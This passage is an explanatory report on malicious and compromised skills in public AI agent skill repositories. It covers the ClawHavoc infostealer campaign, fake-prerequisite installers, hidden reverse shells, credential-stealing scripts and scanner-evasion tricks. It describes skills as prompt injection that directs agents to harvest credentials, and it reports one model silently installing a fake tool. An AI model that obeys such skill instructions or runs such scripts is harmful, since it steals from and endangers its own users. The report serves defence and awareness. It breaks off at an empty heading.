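# Malicious and compromised skills in public agent skill repositories

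## What is an agent skill, and who can publish one?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with code, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task. An agent here is a program in which a language model reads instructions and acts on them through tools such as a command line, the files on a computer, a web browser or an email account. People write skills for filling in PDF forms, summarising videos or reviewing code, and many share them on public sites called skill repositories, where anyone can install them. Since early 2026, researchers have found skills on those sites that steal passwords, install malware or change how the agent behaves.

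The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in 2025 for its Claude models. It released the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025, and agents from many other companies now read skill folders in the same format.

### Inside the folder

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, a text file named SKILL.md that opens with a short block of labelled fields. The only mandatory fields are a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The author writes instructions below the block in ordinary language, in any form and on any subject. The author may also add scripts (programs that the agent can run), reference documents and other material such as templates or images.

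Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) works through a harmless example, a skill that lets Claude fill in PDF forms. Its folder looks roughly like this:

```
pdf/
├── SKILL.md        name, description, main instructions
├── reference.md    additional reference material
├── forms.md        instructions for filling in forms
└── (a script)      Python program that lists a PDF's form fields
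```

Suppose a user has installed this skill along with twenty others. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of all twenty-one into its system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's first message. This takes up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). The model has no other information about the skills at this stage, so each description has to cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The specification gives this example for a PDF skill: "Extract PDF text, fill forms, merge files. Use when handling PDFs."

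Now the user asks for help with a tax form. The request matches the PDF skill's description, so the agent reads that skill's entire SKILL.md, ideally fewer than 5,000 tokens, and doesn't open the other twenty. SKILL.md refers to forms.md for form-filling, so the agent reads that file too. It could have skipped forms.md if the user had only wanted to extract text. Finally, the agent runs the Python script to list the form's fields and continues with the task.

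Anthropic calls this arrangement progressive disclosure. A model can attend to only so much text at once, but a skill can hold any amount of material if the agent opens it piece by piece. The arrangement also matters for security. The skill's author writes the description, which largely determines when the agent loads the rest of the skill, so an author who wants a skill to load often can describe it broadly. The scripts are a bigger concern. Anthropic points out that Claude can run the PDF script without loading the script's code into its context, the text available to the model. This saves tokens, but it also means that an agent can start a program that neither the model nor the user has read.

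The optional "allowed-tools" field lets a skill's author list pre-approved tools that the skill may use. The specification marks the field as experimental and support varies between agents, but where it is supported, a stranger can approve the use of tools on the user's behalf.

The same Anthropic article warns that a malicious skill could direct Claude to send data out or take actions the user never intended. It advises people to install skills only from sources they trust, and otherwise to read every bundled file.

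### OpenClaw, ClawHub and skills.sh

Much of the trouble began around OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram or Signal. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay, and by January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later, so reports from those weeks use all three names for the same program. By 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the project had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their code. Stars are bookmarks and forks are copies, so these figures measure interest better than use.

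ClawHub is OpenClaw's skill repository. It stores the skills that people upload and distributes them to users' agents. At the start of February 2026, the company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills there. By May, Product Hunt's *ClawHub* listing claimed more than 52,700 tools and 12 million downloads. The tool count is self-reported and includes plugins, a different kind of add-on, so the two counts do not give a reliable growth rate for skills.

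The other main repository is skills.sh. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, launched it in the week of 16 to 23 January 2026, according to its community bulletin *January 16, 2026* (2026), along with a command-line program for installing skills. Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* lists seventeen agents on which people had already used the program, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot. Vercel was soon counting more than 35 agents besides Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. An attacker can therefore use one skill to target users of many companies' products.

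skills.sh does not store skills at all. Each one stays in its author's own project on GitHub, and skills.sh lists it, counts its installations and ranks it. For this reason Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* insists that the site is a leaderboard and not a registry. To someone who finds a skill there and installs it, the difference is hard to notice, though it turns out to matter for security. The leaderboard had tracked over 45,000 different skills by early February 2026.

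These totals change quickly, so comparisons between studies need to account for the month of each count. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which sampled 6,309 listings from ClawHub and a third repository, SkillsMP, cites counts for one of the two that rose from 15,082 in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later. The 2,392 publishers in its sample had a median of one listing each. Only 19 had more than twenty, and the largest had 266. Anthropic's *How Vercel built an ecosystem on the open skills standard* reports that people who are not developers wrote some of the most popular skills on skills.sh. An unknown account with a single skill is therefore normal, and a user can infer very little from it.

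### What a publisher needs

In January 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub. The Hacker News, a security news site, described the account's age as the only restriction. It was a weak restriction, because an attacker could register a dozen accounts and wait seven days. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that no skill repository tied a publication to a verified identity, so each attempt took an attacker only the time needed to prepare the folder.

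The ClawHub process has since become longer. According to the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Publishing* guide, the publisher signs in and ClawHub checks that the account has the right to publish under the chosen owner's name. ClawHub then validates the skill's name, version, files and source information, stores the release and starts automated security checks. Under the May version of the guide, new releases stayed hidden from the normal install pages until those checks finished; under the July version, they "may" stay hidden. Skills imported through ClawHub's website, rather than uploaded as a folder, must also come from public, original projects that belong to the signed-in GitHub account, according to OpenClaw's *Skill format* page.

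It is unclear whether the one-week rule still applies. The July guide does not mention account age. OpenClaw's *0.19.0* (2026) release notes of 3 June suggest that ClawHub still looks up the age, but they do not give a minimum. Guides by users disagree. One on ClawHub from April quotes an error message that requires an account at least 14 days old, while ClawHub's *Skill Publish Guide*, also written by a user, still gave one week in June. OpenClaw may have raised the threshold and later lowered it, or one guide may be wrong. In either case, the requirement is a matter of days, and ClawHub does not appear to ask publishers who they are.

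skills.sh asks for less. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of how several skill repositories authenticate publishers, found that skills.sh had no authentication of its own. A skill enters the list when somebody installs it with Vercel's program while usage reporting is on. That somebody could presumably be the author. Vercel does have outside companies audit the listed skills, and Vercel's *About skills.sh* page, as of May 2026, promises to exclude any skill that fails every one of those audits. A skill that passes one and fails the rest can evidently stay. The page also declines to guarantee the safety of any skill and encourages users to read SKILL.md before they install.

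### Malicious, vulnerable and compromised skills

A malicious skill is one that somebody published or altered to harm whoever installs it. A vulnerable skill has a security flaw but shows no sign of such intent. For example, it might include a script that handles file names unsafely, so that a specially named file makes the computer run a command. A compromised skill was harmless when its author published it or the user installed it, but somebody made it malicious later.

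ClawHub's own rules separate malice from error. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* page asks users to report malicious listings to ClawHub, but to take flaws in a skill's code to the skill's publisher, because ClawHub does not repair other people's code. skills.sh is less careful on this point. skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* direct anyone with a problem to the author's GitHub project, which is reasonable for a bug and useless if the author is the attacker. (Vercel's "About" page does at least offer a contact page as well.)

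*Context Matters* describes one way a skill can be compromised. Because skills.sh fetches each skill from GitHub at the moment of installation, the user gets whatever files the current owner of that GitHub address has put there. If an author renames their account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and recreate the project with different files. Anyone who then installs from the old listing receives the stranger's version. GitHub retires the names of projects that have passed a certain number of downloads, which protects popular skills but not small ones. The researchers hold the account names of the exposed skills they found so that nobody else can take them. ClawHub distributes its own stored copies, so it does not have this weakness.

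Skills for security testing belong in none of these categories, although they can look worse than any of them. Companies pay people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and a skill that helps with this work will contain instructions for breaking in. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* policy permits defensive security tools if their publishers present them as tools for authorised review and leave approval to a human. Vercel's automated reviews similarly allow skills that teach hacking, read a computer's settings or contact outside services. They look for concealment and check whether a user could read the skill and understand what it will do. This seems the right test, but it requires judgement, and a program that only searches for suspicious content will count legitimate security tools as threats. Any figure for "dangerous" skills therefore depends heavily on how the researchers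 classified these tools.

### Three routes to harm

The simplest way to do harm through a skill is to tell the user or the agent to install malware. SKILL.md, or the page that describes the skill, presents the malware as something that must be installed first, such as a helper program. In the first large campaign on ClawHub, 335 of the 341 malicious skills used a fake prerequisite of this kind by Koi Security's own count, according to The Hacker News. The malware was usually an infostealer, which collects passwords, access keys, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker. Criminals can rent an infostealer instead of writing one. Atomic Stealer, the one for Apple computers that Koi identified, costs $500 to $1,000 a month. The attack can work without fooling the language model, because a person can carry out the installation by hand. An agent with access to the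 command line may also do it on the person's behalf.

An attacker can also put harmful code in a script in the skill's folder. Koi found skills whose code did useful work but also contained a hidden reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can issue commands on the victim's machine. A user who tries such a skill will see it work as described. Reading SKILL.md carefully may not help either, because the harmful code is in another file and the agent can run it without reading it.

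The remaining route needs no program. The attacker writes instructions in plain English, and the agent carries them out with the tools and access it already has. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that skills in the ClawHub campaign directed agents to find credentials in the places where computers usually keep them and send them away. This is a form of prompt injection, the British programmer Simon Willison's term for text placed where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. Attackers usually hide the text in a web page or an email, and developers can try to train a model to treat such material as information rather than instructions. That defence is poorly suited to skills, because users install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions. In their account of the leaderboard, Vercel's engineers write, "Skills are prompt injections by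 design." A harmful sentence in SKILL.md reaches the model by the same path as the useful ones around it and appears to have the same authority.

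## What malware was found on ClawHub, and how did it reach users?

Most of the malware that researchers traced to ClawHub in early 2026 was hosted elsewhere, and the skills told people or their agents to download it. The first known skill of this kind appeared on 27 January, the day Clawdbot was renamed Moltbot. It was called polymarket-traiding-bot (the attacker's spelling) and promised automatic trading on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), the account aslaep123 published it and added three more skills within two days: reddit-trends, base-agent and bybit-agent.

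Between 31 January and 2 February, attackers uploaded hundreds more malicious skills. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) gave the campaign its name, ClawHavoc. Koi had used an OpenClaw agent to audit every skill on ClawHub, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov then validated the findings.

The skills came from several accounts, but OpenSourceMalware traced all the skills in its report to the same server. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) also found that server and took it as a sign of one coordinated operation. That is plausible, but several criminals could also have rented the same malware and the server behind it, as OpenSourceMalware later suggested about two other accounts.

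The attackers imitated tools that OpenClaw's early users were likely to search for. Koi's list includes 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 for YouTube, 51 for finance and social media, 34 Polymarket bots, 28 supposed auto-updaters and 17 for Google Workspace. These counts are approximate, since Koi's categories add up to slightly more than its total. Cryptocurrency was an obvious target. Bitdefender points out that some tools for Solana, a cryptocurrency network, rely on a plain text file that holds the wallet's private key. Any program that can read the file can take over the wallet.

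### One skill, from listing to theft

VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs at once, traced the attack in one of these skills, "Yahoo Finance", from start to finish in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). The skill's instructions included the usual fake prerequisite, a program that users supposedly had to install first. Some attackers worked hard on the surrounding text. The first skills had 500 to 700 lines of documentation, with a large boxed warning about the missing program that was repeated under setup and troubleshooting.

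On Windows, the instructions led to a password-protected ZIP archive in a stranger's GitHub account and supplied the password. The password was meant to stop antivirus software from scanning the archive's contents. Inside was openclaw-agent.exe, a trojan (a harmful program disguised as a useful one). Koi found that it could record keystrokes and capture passwords and access keys, including those the agent used.

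On a Mac, the instructions sent the user to a page on glot.io, a site where programmers share pieces of code, and told them to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac's command line. Part of the command was in Base64, an encoding that any computer can reverse but people can't read at a glance. The decoded part fetched a script from the attacker's server, and that script fetched and started the malware. In the version that Koi traced, the command also printed a reassuring address for a "Setup-Wizard" but never contacted it.

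The Mac program was an infostealer. Koi, VirusTotal, Bitdefender and *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, all identify it as Atomic Stealer. OpenSourceMalware thought its sample was probably a new strain of a different infostealer, NovaStealer. The case for Atomic Stealer is stronger because Antiy decrypted the settings inside its samples, and Bitdefender reached the same conclusion about a file with the same name as OpenSourceMalware's. The fingerprints that Koi and VirusTotal published for the Windows program and the final Mac program also match exactly, so at least those two companies examined the same malware.

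Trend Micro, another security company, ran a variant of Atomic Stealer delivered by a related group of skills. The file failed macOS's security check. If the user went ahead anyway, a fake dialogue box asked for the Mac's password, and another prompt asked for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. An OpenClaw user might already have granted that permission. The malware then collected documents, Apple Notes, stored passwords, data from 19 browsers and the contents of many kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, packed the files into an archive and uploaded it. It did not take the settings files where people often keep their keys for AI services.

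Users had several chances to stop before this point. Antiy argues that technical users were especially exposed because people who run AI tools are used to installing extra components and pasting in commands. They would hesitate over a program attached to an email, but one more "prerequisite" seemed normal to them.

Whether an agent would carry out the steps for the user depended on its language model. When Trend Micro tested a malicious skill with two models, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. GPT-4o, an older model, sometimes installed the fake tool silently and otherwise kept prompting the user to install it. Even when the agent installed the tool, the variant that Trend Micro analysed asked a person to type the Mac's password, so the agent's role was to make that request look trustworthy. Bitdefender instead describes commands that run in the background without fake pop-ups.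 Both descriptions may be right about different skills, but Bitdefender's does not fit the Atomic Stealer samples that Trend Micro and Antiy analysed, which both displayed a fake password prompt.

### Why the archive contained almost no code

ClawHub distributes each skill as an archive of its files. The archive for "Yahoo Finance" contained hardly any code, and no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it. Antivirus programs mostly look for harmful code, but the attackers had written only instructions and links. VirusTotal's newer Code Insight feature did recognise the skill as dangerous. It uses a language model to read the whole skill and summarise what it would have the user or agent do.

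An attacker who keeps the malware behind an outside page can also replace it without editing the published skill, according to Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A check of the skill's files would find no change.

The malicious skills were easy for a person to spot. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first one within minutes of starting to look, and in many skills the harmful command was in plain view in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. The attack worked because ClawHub had no effective review at the time and most users were not checking skills for malware.

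### Hundreds of copies and an imitation ClawHub tool

One account, hightower6eu, published most of the skills in the campaign's first week. By 2 February, VirusTotal had analysed 314 of them and judged every one malicious. A language model made those judgements, but the skills varied too little for that to be a reason for caution. OpenSourceMalware found that 353 of the skills in its own tally pointed to one of two downloads.

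Most of the account's skills were copies of each other. The account published 28 versions of one auto-updater, each with a different random ending to its name, and did the same with wallet trackers, YouTube tools and Yahoo Finance tools. Someone who searched for a common kind of tool had many chances to pick a malicious one, and removing one copy left the others available. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads of the account's skills, some of which were among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

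A single skill from another account, zaycv, had even more downloads, at 7,743. Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk found it on 2 February. It was named "clawhub" and posed as the official command-line tool for managing skills. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that the listing promised "advanced caching and compression", which would appeal to developers who found the real tool slow. Like the other skills, it directed Windows users to a password-protected ZIP archive and Mac users to a glot.io page that led to the same server.

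ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February. Later that day, Snyk found it again under the name clawdhub1, and the new version soon had nearly 100 installations. Snyk advised anyone who had followed zaycv's installation instructions in the previous two days to assume their computer was compromised.

These download figures don't show how many computers were infected, because the malware never reached people who downloaded a skill but didn't install its "prerequisite". The counter was also easy to manipulate, so an attacker could have inflated a skill's popularity to attract real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly did this with a demonstration skill containing a backdoor, which many real users then downloaded.

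### Why the tallies differ

Within about two weeks, companies published counts ranging from 341 to 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub. These counts overlap, so adding them together would count many skills several times.

| Count published by | Date in 2026 | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | about 1 February | 341 of 2,857 | All skills then on ClawHub |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | 386 | Skills from seven accounts |
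| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository, from twelve accounts |
| SlowMist | 9 February | 472 | Entries flagged as high-risk |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 of over 10,700 | Koi's continued scan as ClawHub grew |

The counts differ partly because they were made at different times. OpenSourceMalware's count rose as its researchers continued searching and the attackers uploaded more skills. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* covered an early version of its report, which listed at least 14 malicious skills for 27 to 29 January. A later version listed more than 230 since 27 January, according to OODA Loop's *Malicious OpenClaw skill targets crypto users on ClawHub*. The final version listed 386, and its figure for the first three days had doubled to 28. Koi's total more than doubled in two weeks, but ClawHub nearly quadrupled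 in size over the same period. Koi says ClawHavoc had by then spread to about 25 new categories, including coding agents, PDF tools and fake security scanners.

Three accounts make up 773 of the 798 packages by which Antiy's total exceeds OpenSourceMalware's. Antiy credits hightower6eu with 677 packages, where OpenSourceMalware counted 354. It also includes 390 packages from sakaen736jih and 60 from moonshine-100rze, neither of which is on OpenSourceMalware's list. Antiy was working from a historical archive, which would include skills that ClawHub had already taken down. It may also have counted successive versions of a skill separately, which would help explain why its figure for hightower6eu is nearly double. Bitdefender confirms that sakaen736jih was a major publisher of these skills, although it found only 199.

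The counts also depend on how each source defines the campaign. Koi attributes 335 of its first 341 skills to ClawHavoc and lists polymarket-traiding-bot, base-agent and bybit-agent as a separate campaign because their fake prerequisite had a different name, "AuthTool". OpenSourceMalware and Antiy treat these skills as the start of the main campaign. Their grouping seems better, since the Mac version of AuthTool came from the same server and used the same trick. However, OpenSourceMalware's count of 386 appears to include at least one skill, tesla-skill, that its own list marks as not malicious.

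The monitoring system of SlowMist, a cryptocurrency security company, flagged 472 entries, which BitDegree's *ClawHub Flooded with Malicious Plugins, SlowMist Issues Warning* describes as "high-risk items". That label could cover vulnerable skills as well as malicious ones, so this number is not directly comparable with the others.

An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, examined nearly as many ClawHub skills as Koi did (2,556) but classed far fewer, only 49, as likely malicious. Two of the accounts it names, zaycv and aslaep123, were active in the campaign's first days. The audit may have used a copy of ClawHub made before hightower6eu's mass uploads, which would explain most of the difference. Its definition of malicious was broader than Koi's in some respects, though. One of the 49 is buy-anything, a shopping skill that collects full credit card details and makes purchases without further approval.

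Koi, Antiy and Snyk all sell security products, and each did its own counting. Still, several of them named the same accounts and recovered the same files, so there is little doubt that a large campaign took place. A cautious estimate is that about a dozen accounts had uploaded several hundred malicious skills by early February, or more than a thousand packages if one accepts Antiy's method. Their share of all public skills depends heavily on which repositories one includes.

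### better-polymarket and other skills with the harm inside

A few skills contained harmful code themselves. One example is better-polymarket, which Koi found along with a related skill, polymarket-all-in-one. Its Python code appeared to provide a working search of Polymarket's betting markets. But one line in the search function, around line 180, contacted an outside server and ran whatever the server returned. When Koi queried the server, it returned a command that opened a reverse shell.

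Unlike the fake prerequisites, this attack did not require the user to install anything extra or type a password. An ordinary search for a market triggered it. Koi thinks the author put the code there because reviewers tend to concentrate on installation steps and obvious entry points. The attacker could also do more than with Atomic Stealer, such as install more malware or try to reach other machines.

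Unlike hightower6eu, the author put the harmful line in the skill's own files, where anyone who read the code closely could find it.

A third skill, rankaj, was simpler. It fetched real weather forecasts, but also read the file where OpenClaw kept its keys for paid AI services and sent the contents to an outside address. Bitdefender describes a similar skill that claimed to synchronise files but kept searching OpenClaw's folders for private keys and sent any it found to the attacker. These skills needed no separate malware, because the agent's own folders already contained keys worth stealing. But only three of Koi's original 341 skills hid the theft or the backdoor in their own code.

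### What researchers found after scanning began

In early February, ClawHub began scanning each new skill with VirusTotal. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* soon reported 40 malicious skills from two accounts that the scans had not caught. The attackers had moved the encoded command from SKILL.md, where a scanner might recognise it, to a polished website for a supposedly official OpenClaw tool. The skill contained only a link to the website and a sentence saying that the user must install the tool first.

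The 39 skills in Trend Micro's report promoted the same fake tool through the same website, so most of them are probably the same skills. Vercel, the company behind skills.sh, hosted the website and had taken it offline by 9 February.

Skills removed from ClawHub could still be available elsewhere. OpenClaw kept a public copy of ClawHub's contents on GitHub, and both OpenSourceMalware and Trend Micro found deleted skills still there. Anyone who copied that collection got the malicious skills as well. Trend Micro also found the skills on skills.sh and SkillsMP, and counted over 2,200 malicious skills across GitHub.

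By around March, the antivirus company ESET had scanned more than 60,000 skills, 28% of which were updates to existing skills. It judged hundreds malicious and thousands suspicious. ESET does not break the total down by repository, so it cannot be used as a later count for ClawHub alone. Its examples include a weather skill much like rankaj and a group of "debugging helpers" that tried to open reverse shells. The helpers connected only to machines on the local network, so ESET suspected that somebody was testing. But they also downloaded scripts that stole login keys and installed a cryptocurrency miner. ESET had seen no skill behave like ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment.

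Unit 42 looked at ClawHub from February to May, when VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner, ClawScan, were both in use, and found five harmful skills that neither had blocked. Two of them, published as late as 17 May, were assistants for TradingView, a site for stock and currency charts. They used the ClawHavoc method almost unchanged, with a false prerequisite and an outside page that supplied an encoded command, but the server and the infostealer were new. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of the two and given no verdict on the other.

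The third skill, omnicogg, delivered Atomic Stealer from the original ClawHavoc server, which was still working more than three months after researchers first exposed it. The skill's author had padded a file with so much meaningless text that many scanners would skip it. The security company JFrog publicly identified the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The remaining two skills made money without installing malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering a question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and use its referral links, which could earn the publisher commission. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list, and the advice would still look impartial to the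 user.

The other, letssendit, directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in a wallet that its operator controlled. The operator would buy a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and then launch it to the public. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated purchases for real demand, and the operator could sell to them at a profit. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme but does not report how much anyone lost.

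OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five is far fewer than the hundreds in February, but Unit 42 presents them as individual cases and does not estimate how many others remained. Its work is also not fully independent of Koi's, because Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product. Still, the TradingView skills are strong evidence that malware using a false prerequisite could get onto ClawHub even after that had become the best-known trick there by May.

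### Has anyone confirmed a theft?

None of these reports names a person or company that lost money or data to a skill from ClawHub. Researchers recovered the malware, and Trend Micro watched it collect and upload files in a test environment. Bitdefender describes a possible outcome in which victims notice nothing "until funds are gone", but gives no actual case. Its finding that OpenClaw was running in hundreds of corporate environments is about use of the agent, not infections. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the campaign based only on Bitdefender's report and names no victim either.

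Some users may have been robbed without knowing it or without connecting the theft to a skill. Infostealers are designed to go unnoticed, and someone whose wallet was emptied may have no reason to suspect a finance skill they installed weeks earlier. The operators of the server that received the files are best placed to know how many thefts succeeded.

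## What can a skill do with the agent's permissions?

On a default OpenClaw installation, a skill can do almost anything the agent can do. It has no account, password or key of its own, so neither the computer nor the user's online accounts can distinguish its actions from the agent's. When a skill's script opens a file, the operating system checks only whether the user's account may open it. When the agent follows a skill's instruction to send a message, the messaging service receives a request from the account that the user connected.

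### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this problem ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without having to select it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if it deems the person in front of it worthy. File permissions on Unix systems work this way. When a program names a file, the system checks whose account the program is running under, but not whether the file is relevant to the task.

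A skill gets its access from the agent, without anyone granting it separately. Its access can therefore grow even if the skill hasn't changed. If someone installs a recipe skill in March and connects their email to the agent in April, the recipe skill then has a way to reach their email.

The confused deputy is a related problem, named after an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains that Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates code, write to any file in the system's own directory so that it could record statistics in a file there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

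The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. It held authority from both the user and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each job. Hardy points out that the code was correct until Tymshare added the extra permission.

An agent that follows a harmful instruction in SKILL.md is a confused deputy of this kind. It has a good reason to hold the user's keys, but the skill's author gets it to use them for something else. A harmful script is closer to a Trojan horse, which Hardy calls the companion problem. The user runs a program, and the program acts with all of the user's authority. A careful model may refuse a harmful instruction, but that doesn't protect the user from a script the model runs without reading.

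Hardy proposed replacing general permissions with specific ones, called capabilities. The user would give the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics. The user could not make the compiler write to the billing file by naming it, because a name would not grant permission to write there. Under such a design, a weather skill might receive permission only to contact one forecasting service.

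### What rankaj could reach

The weather skill rankaj shows what happens without such a design. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), its script fetched the forecast from Open-Meteo, a real weather service, and read the agent's keys from the .env file, a plain text file where users typically also keep keys for other platforms. It sent the file's contents out with the weather data, so the traffic looked like an ordinary response from a weather service.

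The script could read the file and contact a stranger's server without breaking into anything, because the user had access to the file and nothing restricted the agent's connections. Even if the user then deleted the skill, the attacker could keep using the keys until the user cancelled them.

rankaj took one file, but a script in its position could have taken much more. OpenClaw's security guidance from May 2026 lists where the program keeps its credentials, including WhatsApp logins and access to AI models. It also stores transcripts of past conversations on the disk, where any program with access to the user's files can read them.

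What a script like rankaj's can reach depends on where the agent runs it. The table compares a personal computer with two ways of using a container, a walled-off environment with its own files. The entries are based on how each setup works, not on a test of rankaj.

| | Personal computer, no sandbox | Whole agent in a container, running as root | OpenClaw's Docker sandbox, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
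| The agent's keys | Yes | Yes, if the user keeps them in the container | No |
| The user's other files | Whatever the user's account can open | Only folders shared with the container | No |
| The weather service | Yes | Yes, unless the user blocks it | No |
| The attacker's server | Yes | Yes, unless the user blocks it | No |

VirusTotal reports that agents in many containers run by default as root, the administrator account on Linux and similar systems. Another skill, evilweather, was written for that situation. Its instructions offered a one-line command that displayed the London weather and then added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in as root. The command hid the error if the second step failed. The key would have been useful only if the container accepted remote logins and the attacker could reach it over the network, and many small containers meet neither condition.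 VirusTotal calls the skill a proof of concept.

A container around the whole agent protects the rest of the computer but does little to protect the agent's own keys, because the agent needs them inside the container. OpenClaw's sandbox instead runs only the tools in a container and leaves the main program on the host computer. By default, the container has no network access, a read-only system and no special privileges, according to OpenClaw's *Docker backend* page. The tools also cannot access the agent's normal working folder by default, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. If the user shares extra folders, OpenClaw blocks several that usually hold credentials, such as the one for remote-login keys.

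A skill that runs outside the sandbox may be able to use another skill's keys. Suppose a user gives an image-editing skill the key to a paid service. When the agent starts a run, OpenClaw loads that key into the main program's environment, a set of values that programs normally pass to any script they start. The key stays there until the run ends. Unless OpenClaw filters it out, a weather skill's script that runs on the host during the run could read it.

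### Approval prompts, tool lists and sandboxes

OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex all have ways to restrict an agent. Almost none of them restrict a particular skill.

| Agent | Control | What it does | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Command approvals | Blocks commands or asks about them; off by default | The whole agent |
| OpenClaw | Sandbox | Runs tools in a container; off by default | The whole agent or session |
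| OpenClaw | A skill's declared requirements | Decides whether the skill loads | The skill, but only at loading |
| Claude Code | Permission mode | Decides which actions need approval | The whole session |
| Claude Code | Bash sandbox | Confines shell commands | Commands from any skill |
| Codex | Approval policy | Decides when Codex asks | The whole session |
| Codex | Sandbox setting | Limits what commands can change | The whole session |
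| Agents that support it | The "allowed-tools" field | Approves tools in advance | The skill, as a grant |

OpenClaw's *Permission modes* page describes five settings for commands on the user's computer. OpenClaw can block all commands, run only those on an approved list, ask a person about the rest, send the rest to an automatic reviewer first, or run everything. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists running everything as the default for commands outside a sandbox. OpenClaw's May guidance calls this an intentional choice for an assistant with a single trusted user, and not a vulnerability in itself. Trusting the user is defensible, but someone else writes the skill. Under the default setting, a person who ran rankaj would have seen no prompt.

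An approval prompt might not stop a harmful skill. On a Mac, OpenClaw's prompt shows the command, the working folder and, on request, the program's location, but not the files the program will open. A user who has just asked about the weather would see a request to run a weather script and would probably approve it. OpenClaw tries to check that the script has not changed between approval and launch, which stops an attacker from swapping it. This does not protect the user if the script was already harmful when they approved it.

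Approving one command can also give an attacker lasting access. VirusTotal found that better-polymarket, the betting skill with a hidden reverse shell, contacted the attacker's server as soon as the agent loaded its script, even if only to display the help text. The connection could stay open in the background after the agent had finished, letting the attacker run more commands without further approval from the user.

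These approvals apply only to commands. OpenClaw has separate settings for the tools that read files or send messages, and by default an agent with the messaging tool can write to other conversations, including those on other messaging services. A plain-English instruction could therefore lead the agent to misuse these tools without triggering a prompt to approve a command.

The lists a skill declares for itself protect the user even less. The "allowed-tools" field pre-approves tools, so it can only widen what happens without a prompt. OpenClaw's declared requirements name the programs, keys and settings that must be present before a skill loads, but a skill that requires one harmless program can still use others. OpenClaw also has an optional feature that treats programs named by known skills as approved on connected computers, so the publisher's list adds to the user's. An ordinary entry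 on the user's approved list records a program and sometimes its arguments, but not a skill, so a program approved for one skill is available to every other skill on that agent.

In Claude Code, the user normally chooses a permission mode for the session. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 describes the sandbox for shell commands as a separate control that users can combine with most of these modes. In auto mode, a language model approves or denies each action. A project's own settings files, which a stranger may have written, cannot turn auto mode on.

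Claude Code can also pass work to subagents, which are helper agents with their own instructions. Users can't always restrict a risky skill by giving it to a subagent with fewer permissions. Anthropic warns that if the main agent is in one of three permissive modes, every subagent inherits that mode and the user can't override it for individual subagents. In the most permissive mode, subagents have full system access without any permission prompts.

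Codex has one setting for when it asks permission and another for its sandbox. OpenClaw's auto mode typically makes Codex request approval when needed, sends those requests to an automatic reviewer and selects the "workspace-write" sandbox. It also overrides settings that would give Codex full access and let it never ask permission. On Linux, the sandbox depends on operating system features that isolate a program from the rest of the machine. OpenClaw's documentation notes that commands can fail before they start on Ubuntu systems that restrict these features. This is inconvenient, but safer than running them without the sandbox.

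### Does installing a skill give it "complete control"?

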